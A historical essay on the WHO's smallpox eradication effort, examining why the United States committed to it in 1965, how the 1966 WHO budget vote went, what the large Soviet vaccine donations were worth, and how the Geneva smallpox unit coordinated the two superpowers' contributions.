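Manela writes that without American support the programme existed "largely on paper". Donald Henderson, who later ran it, also held that it struggled until the United States backed it. Bhattacharya and Campani disagree, arguing that the work of 1958–67 gave the later campaign its diplomatic and practical foundations, and that its results persuaded governments to expand the effort.

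The WHO trained people to make vaccine, and persuaded the Lister Institute in Britain to accept a South Korean trainee after its director had objected to taking someone from a "small country". Pakistan tried mass vaccination in two eastern districts with 7.6 million people before launching a national campaign in 1961. Brazil began a national campaign in 1962 with vaccine made in its own laboratories, after the WHO's office for the Americas had helped it start producing freeze-dried vaccine. Only three Brazilian states reached the 80% target, but Brazil kept the laboratories.

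The unfavourable account explains why the WHO knew so little about smallpox in 1964, and why so much of the disease remained in India, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. But it mostly describes the WHO's headquarters. Bhattacharya and Campani better explain why many countries already had vaccinators, laboratories and some experience by 1967. Fenner and colleagues concede that governments achieved more in these years than anyone appreciated at the time.

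The claim that this progress persuaded governments to expand the programme is weaker. WHO headquarters did not know about much of the progress, although Candau's 1965 report did credit 12 countries with eradicating smallpox since 1959. Delegates who wanted more money usually pointed to the programme's failures, such as its slow pace and the lack of any fall in reported cases. European governments were also worried about imported cases, which caused 13 outbreaks in Europe in the first few months of 1962.

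Soviet pressure probably helped to keep smallpox on the Assembly's agenda, but the Assembly did not vote substantial money until 1966, after the United States had committed itself. The industrialised countries paid most of the WHO's regular budget and were likely to object to a large increase, so Candau had little reason to propose one in response to Soviet complaints.

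## Why did the United States commit to eradication in 1965?

On 18 May 1965 President Lyndon Johnson pledged American support for eradicating smallpox within ten years, without naming a sum. Six months later the White House announced a large smallpox and measles programme in western and central Africa. American officials had been working there on measles since 1961, and they added smallpox only after the measles campaigns ran into trouble.

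### A measles trial in Upper Volta

In 1960 Paul Lambin, the health minister of newly independent Upper Volta, visited the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and heard about a new measles vaccine. Measles often killed African children. American doctors gave the vaccine together with gamma-globulin, an antibody preparation, because the vaccine alone often caused high fever. Together they cost nearly $2 a child, and the gamma-globulin needed its own needle and syringe. Nobody knew whether children with malnutrition or tuberculosis could safely take the vaccine alone. Lambin proposed a trial in his country, according to *Western and Central Africa*, another chapter of the WHO's official history.

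In 1961 Harry Meyer of the NIH and his colleagues tested the vaccine on 600 children and found it safe and effective without gamma-globulin. Lambin then asked the United States for enough vaccine to protect every young child in the country. Between November 1962 and March 1963 mobile health teams vaccinated 731,548 children, and measles cases fell sharply. Neighbouring governments wanted the same, and in 1964 the US Agency for International Development (AID), which ran American foreign aid, set aside $1,478,000 for campaigns in six more countries.

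The measles campaigns went badly. AID had assumed that every country's mobile teams were as good as Upper Volta's. The vaccine had to stay cold, and the jet injectors that fired it through the skin under high pressure needed electricity and were hard to repair. Most of the countries cut back or stopped their other disease control work to free staff for measles. In December 1964 AID asked the US Communicable Disease Center (CDC), the agency that ran disease control programmes in the field, to send someone to observe for six weeks. Lawrence Altman went and spent six months trying to fix the campaigns, with little success.

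AID expanded the programme anyway. By mid-1965 it had promised help to 11 countries. That June the vaccine's manufacturer brought Lambin to the United States on a tour, and he impressed AID's director so much that the director asked for a plan covering 16 countries. AID then asked the CDC for nine epidemiologists.

### From World Health Day to 18 May

Meanwhile, the White House was looking for something to announce. The United Nations had named 1965, its twentieth anniversary, International Cooperation Year. In June 1964 Johnson had promised to devote the year to new ways of using knowledge for human welfare, and to expand the fight against disease "on every continent". Harlan Cleveland, an Assistant Secretary of State, headed the cabinet-level committee that planned the American contribution.

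Smallpox came up because the WHO had made it the theme of World Health Day on 7 April 1965, after importations of the disease into Europe in 1962–63. Benjamin Blood and James Watt of the US Public Health Service suggested that President Johnson mark the day by committing the United States to worldwide eradication.

Accounts differ on whether the White House released the statement. Manela writes that it did, with minor revisions, and treats the statement as the first tangible sign of American support. In *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, Fenner and colleagues write that "no action was taken". Manela cites two notes between officials, one undated and the other from 12 March. They are good evidence that the White House liked the idea, but a note written almost four weeks before the day cannot show that anyone issued the statement.

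White House records favour the official history. Johnson (1965), *Statements by the President on Announcing U.S. Support for an International Program*, which contains the May pledge, describes it as his second recent announcement on world health for International Cooperation Year. The first, on 21 April, concerned the side effects of drugs. A note printed with Johnson's *Statement by the President on Approving a Recommendation for an International System* describes that drug plan as the first proposal from the government's review for the year. The question remains slightly open because a World Health Day greeting might not have counted as an announcement or a proposal. Most likely the White House issued no such greeting in April, or one so minor that Johnson's staff ignored it a month later.

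Blood and Watt tried again before the World Health Assembly's debate on smallpox in May, and this time they succeeded. Johnson warned that while smallpox existed anywhere "no country is safe from it", and called the technical problems of vaccinating the world "minimal". He offered three things:

- full support for a WHO programme that aimed to finish within a decade
- staff and other resources for the WHO's office for the Americas
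- help in setting up vaccine laboratories in developing countries.

He offered no programme in Africa. But Manela found that four days later the US embassy in Togo wrote to Washington that adding smallpox vaccination to existing health programmes was a "tremendous opportunity for dramatizing" the pledge.

### Henderson's case for smallpox

At the CDC, Donald Henderson examined AID's request for nine epidemiologists, most of whom would have to come from his surveillance section. He thought the measles programme was a bad idea. AID planned to vaccinate the young children in a quarter of each country every year for four years, and then leave the governments to continue the vaccinations themselves. In Henderson and Klepac (2013), *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox*, he recalled that measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose, while these governments could not afford even yellow fever vaccine at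 ten cents.

The benefit also would not last. Almost all measles cases in Africa were in young children, so within three or four years enough unvaccinated children would have been born for the disease to return to its old level. By then, parents would expect the vaccine, and governments would be withdrawing it just as the epidemics came back. Eradicating measles from the region would have solved the problem, but even rich countries had not eliminated it at home.

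The United States had already made promises to 11 governments, so AID would not cancel the programme. Henderson and his colleagues proposed adding smallpox eradication to it. Smallpox vaccine cost one or two cents a dose, a price governments could afford to keep paying. If smallpox disappeared from the whole region, health workers would have to deal only with occasional imported cases.

The CDC also had a new tool to offer, a jet injector that could deliver vaccine into the skin, as smallpox vaccination requires. Earlier jet injectors delivered vaccine under the skin. Aaron Ismach, who worked in a US Army laboratory, had designed a nozzle that solved this problem, and then an injector powered by a foot pedal. In a trial in Brazil early in 1965, vaccinating with the injector cost a third as much as the usual method. It later proved less useful than its supporters had hoped, but in 1965 it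 made mass vaccination look quick and cheap.

The CDC wanted to cover the whole region because nomads constantly crossed the borders between its countries. That included Nigeria, which had more people than all the other countries combined. Henderson and Klepac put the proposed budget at $35 million over five years, while AID had expected to spend $7 million. AID's staff had never considered controlling smallpox, let alone eradicating it. But Johnson's staff supported the plan when they learned of it, and on 23 November the White House announced campaigns to protect 105 million people in 18 countries. Henderson was surprised that Johnson had accepted the proposal in full. The May pledge probably made this much easier, because the CDC was offering to carry out something the president had already promised.

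According to *Western and Central Africa*, the decision was not "a considered policy judgement" to support the WHO's programme. This account is fairly convincing because Henderson, who co-wrote the official history, had no obvious reason to make his own government's decision look accidental. African governments mainly wanted measles vaccine. Three CDC directors acknowledge this in the foreword to Ogden's *CDC and The Smallpox Crusade* (1987) and conclude that partners with different and even conflicting priorities can still build a programme together.

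Most of the national programmes began early in 1967, and the number of participating countries grew to 20. AID paid, the CDC gave technical direction, and national health workers did most of the vaccinating. Governments in the region reported about 11,100 smallpox cases in 1967 and 66 in 1970. All 66 were in Nigeria, and the last was found in May 1970, even though the country had been through a civil war in the meantime. Few people had expected such quick results in countries with so few roads and clinics.

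### What Washington wanted

International Cooperation Year best explains the timing of the pledge. The White House needed something to announce, and Manela describes smallpox eradication as relatively inexpensive and uncontroversial, though many other health projects would also have fit that description.

Expert opinion helps explain the choice of smallpox. By the early 1960s malaria eradication was falling short, and in 1962 Watt asked fellow members of the American Public Health Association which diseases to eradicate. James Perkins, head of the National Tuberculosis Association, answered that eradicating smallpox was "almost certainly" possible and malaria only "perhaps". He also thought it would be healthy to prove "just once" that people could eradicate a disease on purpose. Manela attributes these views to two different experts and treats them as part of a professional consensus, but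 according to his notes Perkins wrote both letters. A memorandum by another specialist, Aidan Cockburn, also put smallpox first. The evidence of a consensus is therefore weaker than it looks, but Watt had clearly heard the case for smallpox before he pressed the idea on the White House in 1965.

The failure of malaria eradication helped the case for smallpox eradication in Washington only because American specialists blamed the difficulties on malaria itself. Others concluded that no disease could be eradicated, and at the WHO the failure weakened the case.

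Manela also argues that the Vietnam War was damaging America's reputation in poor countries, and that Johnson wanted to repair it. This is plausible for 1965, when American combat troops arrived in Vietnam. But Manela cites no document that connects the war with smallpox, and Johnson had promised to expand disease control in June 1964, before the main escalation. The war may have made the White House keener on a project it already had reasons to want.

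Johnson himself stressed the need to protect the United States from imported smallpox, which was a sound reason to commit to eradication. The United States then estimated that routine smallpox vaccination cost it $20 million a year, and later studies raised the estimate to almost $150 million. Still, self-protection did little to shape the programme. The CDC chose western and central Africa because AID was already vaccinating there, and nobody seems to have asked whether smallpox was more likely to reach the United States from Lagos or from Delhi.

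Officials gave a different reason when they spoke to Americans who distrusted foreign aid. Manela found an undated speech on the country's "worldwide offensive against disease" in the files of Joseph Califano, one of Johnson's aides. The speaker set aside "all soft-spoken questions of humanity and brotherhood" and appealed to "hard-headed self-interest", arguing that communism spread most easily amid disease and poverty, and that an ally "doubled up by disease" was no use in the fight against communism. To foreign audiences, Johnson offered to work with any interested country, and his May statement did not mention communism or the Soviet Union, whose proposal he was endorsing.

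The speech is good evidence of how officials defended health aid at home. It is much weaker evidence that anti-communism led Johnson to choose smallpox, because it is a single document about health aid in general, and officials had made the same argument for malaria eradication in the 1950s. The two messages also did not have to be consistent, since the programme could appeal to internationalists as a step beyond the Cold War and to hard-line anti-communists as a way of winning it.

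The historian Bob Reinhardt attributes the commitment mainly to Johnson's domestic politics. In *The Global Great Society and the US commitment to smallpox eradication* (2010), he presents the smallpox pledge as part of an attempt to extend the Great Society, Johnson's programme of laws on poverty, health and education, to the rest of the world. Reinhardt's *The End of a Global Pox* (2015) also treats eradication as an exercise of American technological, medical and political power. In *The Fascinating Puzzlement over Smallpox Eradication*, he credits the internationalism of Great Society liberals with making eradication possible.

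Johnson often linked his domestic agenda to needs abroad. In *Remarks by President Johnson*, he told an audience at the Smithsonian Institution that the dream of a Great Society "does not stop at the water's edge". When promoting domestic health legislation, he mentioned measles deaths in Upper Volta alongside diseases that Americans had already conquered.

Bhattacharya and Campani object that Reinhardt barely mentions the Assembly's 1958 decision and ignores what followed from it. This is a fair criticism of the claim that American liberalism made eradication possible, since many countries had stopped smallpox before Johnson said anything about it. Reinhardt's argument is stronger as an account of American policy, because a president with Johnson's faith in public programmes was more likely than most to approve a plan costing five times what his aid agency had expected. But the plan came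 from Lambin's interest in measles and Henderson's objections to AID, not from Johnson.

### The vote on the WHO's budget

Johnson's pledge did not include funding eradication through the WHO. At the World Health Assembly in May 1965, the American delegation opposed a dedicated smallpox budget, preferring donations and direct aid. Members declared smallpox eradication "one of the major objectives" of the organization, but the declaration committed no money.

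The WHO's finances may help explain the American position. The United States paid about a third of the WHO's budget, so it would have to pay about a third of any increase, and the WHO would decide where the money went. If the United States gave aid directly, it could choose the countries, send its own staff and take the credit. Fenner and colleagues do not say how much these considerations mattered, but most industrialised countries opposed large budget increases at United Nations agencies on principle.

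Donations had already failed to fund eradication, so for 1967 the Director-General, Marcolino Candau, proposed a separate $2,415,000 for smallpox on top of the WHO's ordinary budget. Members had been voting for eradication since 1959 and would now have to show whether they were willing to pay for it. Henderson, on loan from the CDC, and Isao Arita, the Japanese doctor who handled smallpox at headquarters, helped write the plan. They estimated that eradication would take ten years and cost $180 million, including $48.5 million in international aid.

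The extra dues were small compared with what rich countries were already spending on the disease. The United States would pay about $802,000 more a year. Britain would pay about $165,000 more, but it was already spending $650,000 a year on routine vaccination and had spent $3.8 million on imported outbreaks in 1962–63. Even so, when the Executive Board discussed the plan in January 1966, most members thought $1 million was enough for the first year.

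At the Assembly in May, the French delegate, E. J. Aujaleu, argued that the WHO's budget should not grow faster than the economies of the countries that paid for most of it. He proposed a lower total, with about $1 million for smallpox. The Soviet Union supported him. A year earlier its delegate had promised to back "any concrete proposal" for speeding up the programme, and it now had one in front of it. The Americans offered a compromise with $1.4 million for smallpox. Delegates voted on the three totals in turn, and each needed two-thirds of the votes cast for and against:

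| Proposal | Total budget (US$) | For smallpox (US$) | Votes needed | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 50,000,000 | about 1 million | 56 | 18 | 66 | 17 |
| United States | 50,415,000 | about 1.4 million | 60 | 36 | 54 | 7 |
| Director-General | 51,515,000 | 2,415,000 | 58 | 60 | 26 | 12 |

Candau's budget passed with two votes to spare, the narrowest margin for any budget in the WHO's history. Fenner and colleagues give only the totals, so it is unclear how either superpower voted on it, but both had argued for spending less. The Soviet Union, which had proposed eradication and complained for years about the lack of money, wanted to give it less than half of what the plan required.

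Developing countries carried the vote. Nineteen of them spoke for Candau's budget, as did Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Bhattacharya and Campani also credit eastern European countries, but that is hard to reconcile with the debate, in which Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Poland and Romania all said they could not accept the budget as it stood. Yugoslavia did want the full sum for smallpox, though within the lower American total.

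Johnson's African programme indirectly helped the WHO's smallpox budget to pass, even though his own delegation had wanted a smaller one. Delegates from western and central Africa, whose governments were expecting American help with smallpox and measles, were among the budget's strongest supporters. Henderson later claimed that their support had made the result "a certainty". That is too strong for a margin of two, but the budget would very probably have failed without them.

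The new money was about ten times what the WHO had set aside for smallpox in 1966, but it came to less than $60,000 for each of the 41 countries in the plan. It also hardly grew; according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, the WHO's yearly spending on smallpox from its regular budget seldom exceeded $2.4 million after inflation. By Ogden's account, the United States spent $32 million on the whole campaign over ten years.

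### Was Candau for or against?

Henderson and Arita, who wrote the plan with Candau's staff, later described him very differently. In *Smallpox: dispelling the myths*, a 2008 interview in the WHO's Bulletin, Henderson called him "very much opposed" to the programme because he feared a second failure after malaria. Candau also believed that American delegates had talked the Assembly into it. According to Henderson, he therefore asked for an American to run the programme, and for Henderson by name, so that the United States would share the blame if the programme failed. Bhattacharya and Campani compared the two men's memoirs and found that Arita remembered Candau defending the goal of eradication before the Executive Board in 1966 and fighting to strengthen the national programmes.

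Just after the vote, Candau told the WHO's regional directors privately that he was not sure eradication was feasible. His ordinary budget for 1967 contained only $200,000 for smallpox, the smallest amount since 1963. But he also helped the programme. In early 1965 Karel Raška, the Czechoslovak epidemiologist in charge of communicable diseases, persuaded him to create a separate Smallpox Eradication Unit, though its only staff were Arita and a secretary. Candau flew to Washington to assure American officials of the WHO's support for their African plans. He also put the full $2.4 million to the Assembly after most of the Board had asked for less.

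If Candau had been determined to stop the programme, he would have settled for the Board's $1 million. He may have expected the Assembly to refuse the larger sum and so free him from a campaign he did not believe in, but none of his known statements prove it. A simpler explanation is that he doubted eradication would work but still gave members a fair chance to fund it. The story about sharing the blame depends on Henderson's account, given four decades later, though it is consistent with what Candau told the regional directors.

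Henderson did not want the job. He was busy hiring staff and buying equipment for the African programme, and he thought the WHO's budget too small even to buy the vaccine it needed. He moved to Geneva in November 1966, two months before both programmes were due to begin.

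## How much vaccine did the Soviet Union give, and what did it gain?

Henderson was right to worry about vaccine. The WHO expected that endemic countries and their neighbours would have to vaccinate about 300 million people a year. At one or two US cents a dose, the vaccine alone would have cost $3–6 million a year, more than the WHO's smallpox budget. So the WHO decided to buy none, according to *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, another chapter of its official history. Endemic countries would make what they could, some would get vaccine directly from foreign governments, and donations to the WHO would cover the rest. Most of the donated vaccine came from the Soviet Union.

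### Counting the doses

The Soviet Union gave more than 1.4 billion doses directly to other governments between 1958 and 1979, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*. It also gave 298 million of the 465 million doses that the WHO received from 1967 to 1984. CSIS gives only the first figure as the Soviet total, while Manela adds the two to get nearly 1.7 billion.

Manela's total is probably the better one, but it omits the original 25 million doses, which reached the WHO between 1960 and 1964 and would raise the total to about 1.72 billion. The official history is also loosely worded, so the 1,400 million might already include gifts through the WHO. If it does, the lower total would be right. The WHO kept about 100 million of the doses it received from the Soviet Union and five other countries as an emergency reserve, and the programme never needed them.

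The United States gave more than 190 million doses directly, mostly to western and central Africa, and only 2.4 million through the WHO. No other country gave nearly as much as the Soviet Union. Canada, the second-largest donor of vaccine to the WHO, gave 41 million doses in all, less than half of what the Soviet Union sent India each year in the early 1960s. Most rich countries made smallpox vaccine in small laboratories for their own use, and preferred liquid vaccine because they could refrigerate it.

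Governments donated about 2.1 billion doses in total, roughly four-fifths of them Soviet. That total leaves out the vaccine that endemic countries made for themselves, although Manela treats a similar figure as all the vaccine used in the campaign. By 1971 laboratories in the endemic regions were producing about 250 million doses a year, and Indian laboratories alone made 606 million between 1972 and 1977. The endemic countries may well have made as much vaccine as the Soviet Union donated.

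Bhattacharya and Campani's distrust of the official history matters less here, because it had both American and Soviet authors. The bigger problem is that much of the aid came as goods, and the history warns that its figures look more precise than they are.

### American money beside Soviet vaccine

The official history records these contributions from the two governments:

| Contribution | Soviet Union | United States |
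|---|---|---|
| Doses given directly to governments | over 1,400 million | over 190 million |
| Doses given through the WHO, 1967–84 | 298.1 million | 2.4 million |
| Cash to the Special Account, 1967–79 | none | $6.3 million |
| Goods to the Special Account, 1967–79 | $3.5 million | $1.3 million |
| Direct aid to governments, 1967–79 | $5.3 million | $17.4 million |
| Total value, 1967–79 | $8.8 million | $25.0 million |

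American aid covered much besides vaccine. In western and central Africa, the United States supplied almost everything except the salaries of national staff, petrol and vehicle repairs. In Ethiopia, the US Public Health Service gave nearly $2 million to lease helicopters, and AID added $3 million for the programme there. According to CSIS, more than 100 American technical staff worked on the campaign as a whole. The Soviet Union also sent specialists but gave no cash.

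International support from 1967 to 1979 came to about $98 million, twice what the WHO had forecast. About $34 million of this came from the WHO's regular budget. Sweden gave $15.7 million, more than the Soviet Union's recorded contribution. The endemic countries spent $200 million, according to the Center for Global Development, so foreign aid paid for only about a third of the campaign.

Histories put American spending at either $25 million, the sum in the table, or $32 million. CSIS gives the higher figure without breaking it down, so the reason for the difference is uncertain. The $32 million may include aid from before 1967, some of which the international commission that certified eradication counted in its 1980 report but the official history later removed. It may also include staff costs such as Henderson's salary, which the CDC kept paying while he worked in Geneva.

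The $25 million is the better figure for direct American gifts because its parts are known, but it excludes the American share of the WHO's regular budget. That share was about a third, or some $11 million, which brings the total cost to the United States to around $36 million. Manela describes the $25 million as payments to the programme's own account, but only $7.6 million went there and the rest was direct aid.

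The table also leaves out most of what both governments did for India before the Intensified Programme, including the American gift of $23 million in rupees. The Soviet Union gave India, Burma, Afghanistan and some other countries about 700 million doses between 1961 and 1966, half of all the vaccine it ever gave directly.

### What was the vaccine worth?

Donor governments decided what value the WHO should record for their vaccine. The Soviet government put its first 25 million doses at $285,000, or about 1.1 cents each. The Netherlands used nearly the same price. Britain, however, valued the 4 million doses it gave in 1964 at $224,000, or 5.6 cents each, according to figures in *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*. The value of 1.4 billion Soviet doses therefore depends heavily on the price chosen:

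| Price per dose | Source of the price | Value of 1.4 billion doses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 cents | Soviet valuation of the first 25 million doses | $16 million |
| 1.7 cents | Average value that donors put on their vaccine | $24 million |
| 3–4 cents | Estimated production cost in industrialised countries, early 1970s | $42–56 million |
| 5.6 cents | British valuation, 1964 | $78 million |

The production cost is the most useful of these prices because it comes closest to what donors gave up. Soviet laboratories may have had lower costs, since they made vaccine on a very large scale. But the Soviet valuation is poor evidence of those costs, because officials in a planned economy could set a price without regard to production costs.

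From 1967 to 1979, the Soviet Union gave roughly 700 million doses directly and at least 244 million through the WHO. The official history values all this at $8.8 million, less than a cent a dose, so either the Soviet Union priced its vaccine very low or the accounts omit some of it. At 3–4 cents a dose, the same vaccine would be worth $28–38 million. Pricing American vaccine at 4 cents would add less than $8 million to the American total of $25 million for the same years. By this rough estimate, the two governments gave about the same amount, although the official table shows the American contribution as nearly three times as large.

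The gift may have been worth more to the programme than even its production cost, because for years nobody else could have supplied the vaccine. After Candau's appeal for India, the WHO accepted 6.6 million doses, about as many as the Soviet Union sent there every three and a half weeks. Direct Soviet gifts from 1961 to 1966 were worth about $8 million at the Soviet Union's own low price, more than six times what the WHO and its office for the Americas spent on smallpox from 1960 to 1966. After 1967, free vaccine let the WHO spend its small budget on advisers, training, vehicles and equipment.

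There are also reasons to value the gift less highly. In 1962 India's delegate told the World Health Assembly that his country was short of vehicles and refrigeration equipment, not vaccine or expertise, and delegates from Sudan and Pakistan argued much the same. India may have been wrong about having enough vaccine, since it was asking for more a year later. But if it received 100 million Soviet doses a year from 1962 to 1966, it had 500 million doses in addition to those its own laboratories made, and it recorded only 440 million vaccinations in that period. Waste probably explains much of the gap. Vaccine soon lost its strength once its container was opened, and many containers held 100 doses or more, far too many for a vaccinator in a small village.

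In 1968 vaccinators began using the bifurcated needle, which needed less vaccine per person. Its two prongs held a small drop, so the amount counted as one dose could protect up to four people. WHO staff kept counting doses the old way and estimated that, allowing for waste, each recorded dose had vaccinated about two people.

By the mid-1970s the programme needed money more than vaccine. In February 1976 Henderson warned that funds for Ethiopia, where the last known cases were, would run out in April or May. At the end of that year the WHO had almost 37 million doses in stock. Soviet vaccine mattered most before 1973, when some countries at times had only enough vaccine for another week or two.

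### Who received it

By January 1959 the Soviet Union had offered help against smallpox to Burma, Cambodia, Ghana, Guinea, India, Indonesia, Iraq and Pakistan. Most were former colonies that belonged to neither Cold War alliance. Guinea had become independent of France in October 1958, and Iraq had overthrown a pro-Western king that July. Pakistan was an American ally, but it had just had a severe smallpox epidemic, during which Moscow sent it vaccine.

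The list makes sense only partly as public health policy. India, Pakistan and Indonesia had more people at risk than any other endemic countries except China. But Cambodia and Iraq were about to stop transmission, and Ghana and Guinea were small. The choice of these smaller countries is easier to explain by diplomacy than by the spread of the disease. The list also omitted Afghanistan and Iran, from which travellers were bringing smallpox into the Soviet Union, although Moscow may already have been in touch with them.

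An offer did not always lead to regular deliveries. The main recipients in the 1960s were India, Burma and Afghanistan. India, which had the most smallpox of any country, probably received about 500 million of the 700 million doses that Moscow gave directly between 1961 and 1966. These gifts went where vaccine could do a lot of good, whatever Moscow had hoped to gain from its first offers.

The WHO decided where to send the vaccine donated through it. Between 1967 and 1979, it distributed more than 360 million doses to some 70 countries and organizations. Pakistan received the most, 69.5 million, followed by Zaire with 40.8 million and Bangladesh with 36.4 million. More than 60% of the WHO's donated vaccine was Soviet, so the Soviet Union was in effect helping to protect people in Pakistan and Zaire, which were both friendly with the United States.

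### Why Moscow gave most of it directly

The Soviet Union gave about four-fifths of its donated vaccine directly to other countries instead of through the WHO. Historians can only infer why. Direct donations let Moscow choose the recipients and take the credit, which mattered to a government that insisted on clear Soviet labels for its malaria supplies. Before 1967, the WHO also tested and shipped donated vaccine too slowly to help a country in the middle of a campaign. The Soviet government was also short of dollars, so giving vaccine suited it better than giving money.

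None of these motives was unique to the Soviet Union. The United States gave almost 99% of its vaccine, and about 70% of its aid by value, directly rather than through the WHO. The Soviet Union came to rely more on the WHO as the programme improved. Only about 3% of its donated vaccine went through the WHO before 1967, but roughly a quarter did from 1967 to 1979. That change is hard to explain if Moscow cared only about gratitude from individual governments.

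Soviet production made gifts on this scale possible. A WHO survey in 1967 identified six laboratories in the Soviet Union that made freeze-dried vaccine, while most European countries that produced it had one. The gifts of 1961–66 averaged about 117 million doses a year, more than the whole output Zhdanov had announced in 1959, so production must have grown.

The supply was also fairly steady. In May 1967 Henderson asked Dmitry Venediktov, the deputy health minister who led the Soviet delegation, to keep supplying vaccine. By Henderson's account, Venediktov could not officially promise anything beyond the next year, but he explained that once the economic plan contained a production quota for vaccine, factories would probably meet it every year. By contrast, many other donors did not start making vaccine until the WHO asked for it.

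The figures mostly support Venediktov. In 1967 WHO staff were counting on 25 million Soviet doses a year, and from then until 1979 they received between 19 and 23 million a year on average. That was somewhat less than the pledge but far more than any other donor gave. Quotas did not guarantee quality, and some early Soviet batches failed the WHO's tests.

### What influence did it buy?

CSIS describes the programme as a way for both superpowers to compete for influence in developing countries. There is good evidence that both wanted influence, but much less evidence that the vaccine brought the Soviet Union any. None of these histories identifies a government that changed its foreign policy, or its vote at the World Health Assembly, because of Soviet vaccine. Some government may still have done so, because the histories draw mainly on WHO and American records, and an Indian or Burmese official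 who felt grateful to Moscow would have had little reason to tell the WHO.

India received the most vaccine, so it is the best test of whether the donations gave Moscow influence. It didn't have to choose between Moscow and Washington, since both were helping its campaign. The vaccine was also too cheap to give Moscow much power over India. At the Soviet price, 100 million doses a year were worth little more than $1 million. Manela contrasts smallpox aid with American food aid, which President Johnson tried to use to pressure India. Cutting off the vaccine would have been an odd threat, because more smallpox in South Asia meant a greater risk of importing cases into the Soviet Union.

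India did not depend on Soviet vaccine for long, though a donor seeking lasting influence would have wanted it to. With help from the WHO and UNICEF, Indian laboratories raised their output from 53 million doses in 1972 to 141 million in 1975. India later gave 15 million doses to the WHO and sent more directly to Bangladesh, Nepal and Sri Lanka.

The Soviet Union's vaccine donations gave it a strong claim to be heard inside the WHO, but it gained only limited influence there. By the end of 1966 it had given more than 700 million doses, yet an American got the job of running the Intensified Programme. Soviet officials protested that the programme had been their idea and that one of their own should lead it. They had also lost the budget debate of 1966.

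The vaccine did bring the Soviet Union recognition. Henderson took care to credit it with starting the programme, Soviet epidemiologists held WHO posts, and a Moscow laboratory and the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta shared the work of analysing specimens at the most advanced level. This was a real gain in standing for a country that had been absent from the WHO until 1957, though its 1958 proposal and the skill of its scientists had earned part of it. Manela argues that the WHO also served as a neutral party that both superpowers could allow to take the credit, since neither would have conceded it to the other. If so, the Soviet Union had to accept less recognition than its vaccine might have earned in exchange for American help in completing eradication.

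## How did the WHO unit make the two contributions work together?

In 1967 the World Health Assembly asked the WHO to coordinate all smallpox work, including the aid that governments gave each other directly, but gave it no power over those governments. Both superpowers gave most of their help directly, so the Smallpox Eradication Unit in Geneva had to rely on persuasion to combine Soviet vaccine and American money in one campaign.

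### Ten people in Geneva

Karel Raška, who had persuaded Candau to create the unit, came from Czechoslovakia, a Soviet ally. He remained in charge of communicable diseases until early 1970 and strongly favoured surveillance, the systematic reporting and investigation of cases, as did Henderson's colleagues at the CDC. Raška and Henderson, the unit's American chief, therefore agreed on method from the start.

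According to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1980*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, the unit had only ten staff for most of the programme: four medical officers, an administrative officer, a technical officer and four secretaries. Henderson was chief from 1966 to 1977. Isao Arita, who had been a WHO adviser in Liberia, worked under him and then ran the unit until 1985. Senior WHO officials had thought even ten too many, because they expected the unit to do little more than make sure countries had supplies for mass vaccination. They refused requests for more staff, partly because member states wanted a small headquarters. Worldwide, the WHO never had more than 150 professional staff working on smallpox in any year, while national programmes at times employed as many as 150,000 people.

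The unit also had little control over the WHO's own regional offices. Regional directors were elected and answered to the governments of their regions. Their offices recruited most field staff, and WHO procedure required all letters between Geneva and a country to pass through them. A simple question about a national programme could take months to answer. When Uganda ran short of vaccine, a telex sent through official channels took eight or nine weeks. To avoid these delays, the unit and field staff sent each other copies directly while the originals went through the regional offices.

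Regional offices could hinder the unit in other ways. One assigned a well-qualified candidate, whom the unit had spent months recruiting, to a different programme. The African office, which covered the most countries, gave responsibility for smallpox to an adviser who also handled other diseases. Manela found that, months after the 1966 budget vote, two of Candau's deputies had told the regions to be ready to spend smallpox resources on basic health services.

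Candau left the unit largely alone, and its staff seldom met him. They could therefore change policy quickly but had trouble persuading regional directors and donors to follow. So Henderson had a strong reason to keep both superpowers on his side, since they could pressure governments that the unit could not.

### Henderson and Venediktov

Soviet officials had objected to an American chief, so Henderson was apprehensive when he asked Venediktov in May 1967 to keep supplying the vaccine. By Henderson's account, which Manela quotes, Venediktov replied, "we have checked you out", and said that the Soviets now considered Henderson honest, a good scientist and interested only in eradicating smallpox. Venediktov said Henderson would have their "full support".

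The story comes from an article Henderson published in 1998, and Manela cites no Soviet record of the conversation. But Soviet behaviour afterwards fits it. The Soviet Union kept sending vaccine, and by late July Henderson had been to Moscow to discuss the programme.

The unit also had a Soviet doctor on its staff almost continuously. Georgii Nikolaevskii joined as a medical officer in 1967, followed by Anatolii Slepushkin in 1971 and Alexander Gromyko in 1977. These appointments look like compensation to the Soviet Union for losing the top job, although the official history mentions no such bargain. In 1976 another Soviet epidemiologist, Ivan Ladnyi, became the Assistant Director-General responsible for smallpox, which made him Henderson's superior for Henderson's last months in Geneva.

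### One standard for all vaccine

Before 1967 the WHO tested only the vaccine that governments donated to it, which averaged 7 million doses a year, less than 2% of what the endemic countries needed. WHO officials considered vaccine that one government gave directly to another a matter for those two governments, so most Soviet vaccine went into use without a WHO test. In a 2009 interview with the Los Angeles Times, Henderson said that vaccine was the problem that had startled him most.

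Arita began by surveying the producers. In February 1967 the unit sent questionnaires to 77 laboratories in 52 countries. Fifty-nine replied, including at most one of the six in the Soviet Union, according to the figures in *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*.

The questionnaire asked how recent batches compared with the WHO's standard, which had three parts:

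- **Strength.** Technicians put diluted vaccine on the membrane of a chick embryo and counted the pocks, or spots, that the virus produced. Each millilitre of vaccine had to contain enough virus to make at least 100 million pocks.
- **Heat stability.** The dried vaccine had to be just as strong after four weeks at 37 °C.
- **Cleanliness.** Each millilitre had to contain fewer than 500 bacteria, none of them capable of causing disease.

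Only 31 laboratories reported that their last three batches had all been strong enough when made, and only 16 reported that all three had passed the heat test. These were the producers' own results. When the WHO arranged independent tests of 35 batches meant for the campaign, 22 failed. The official history concludes that no more than 10% of the vaccine then in use in endemic countries met the standard.

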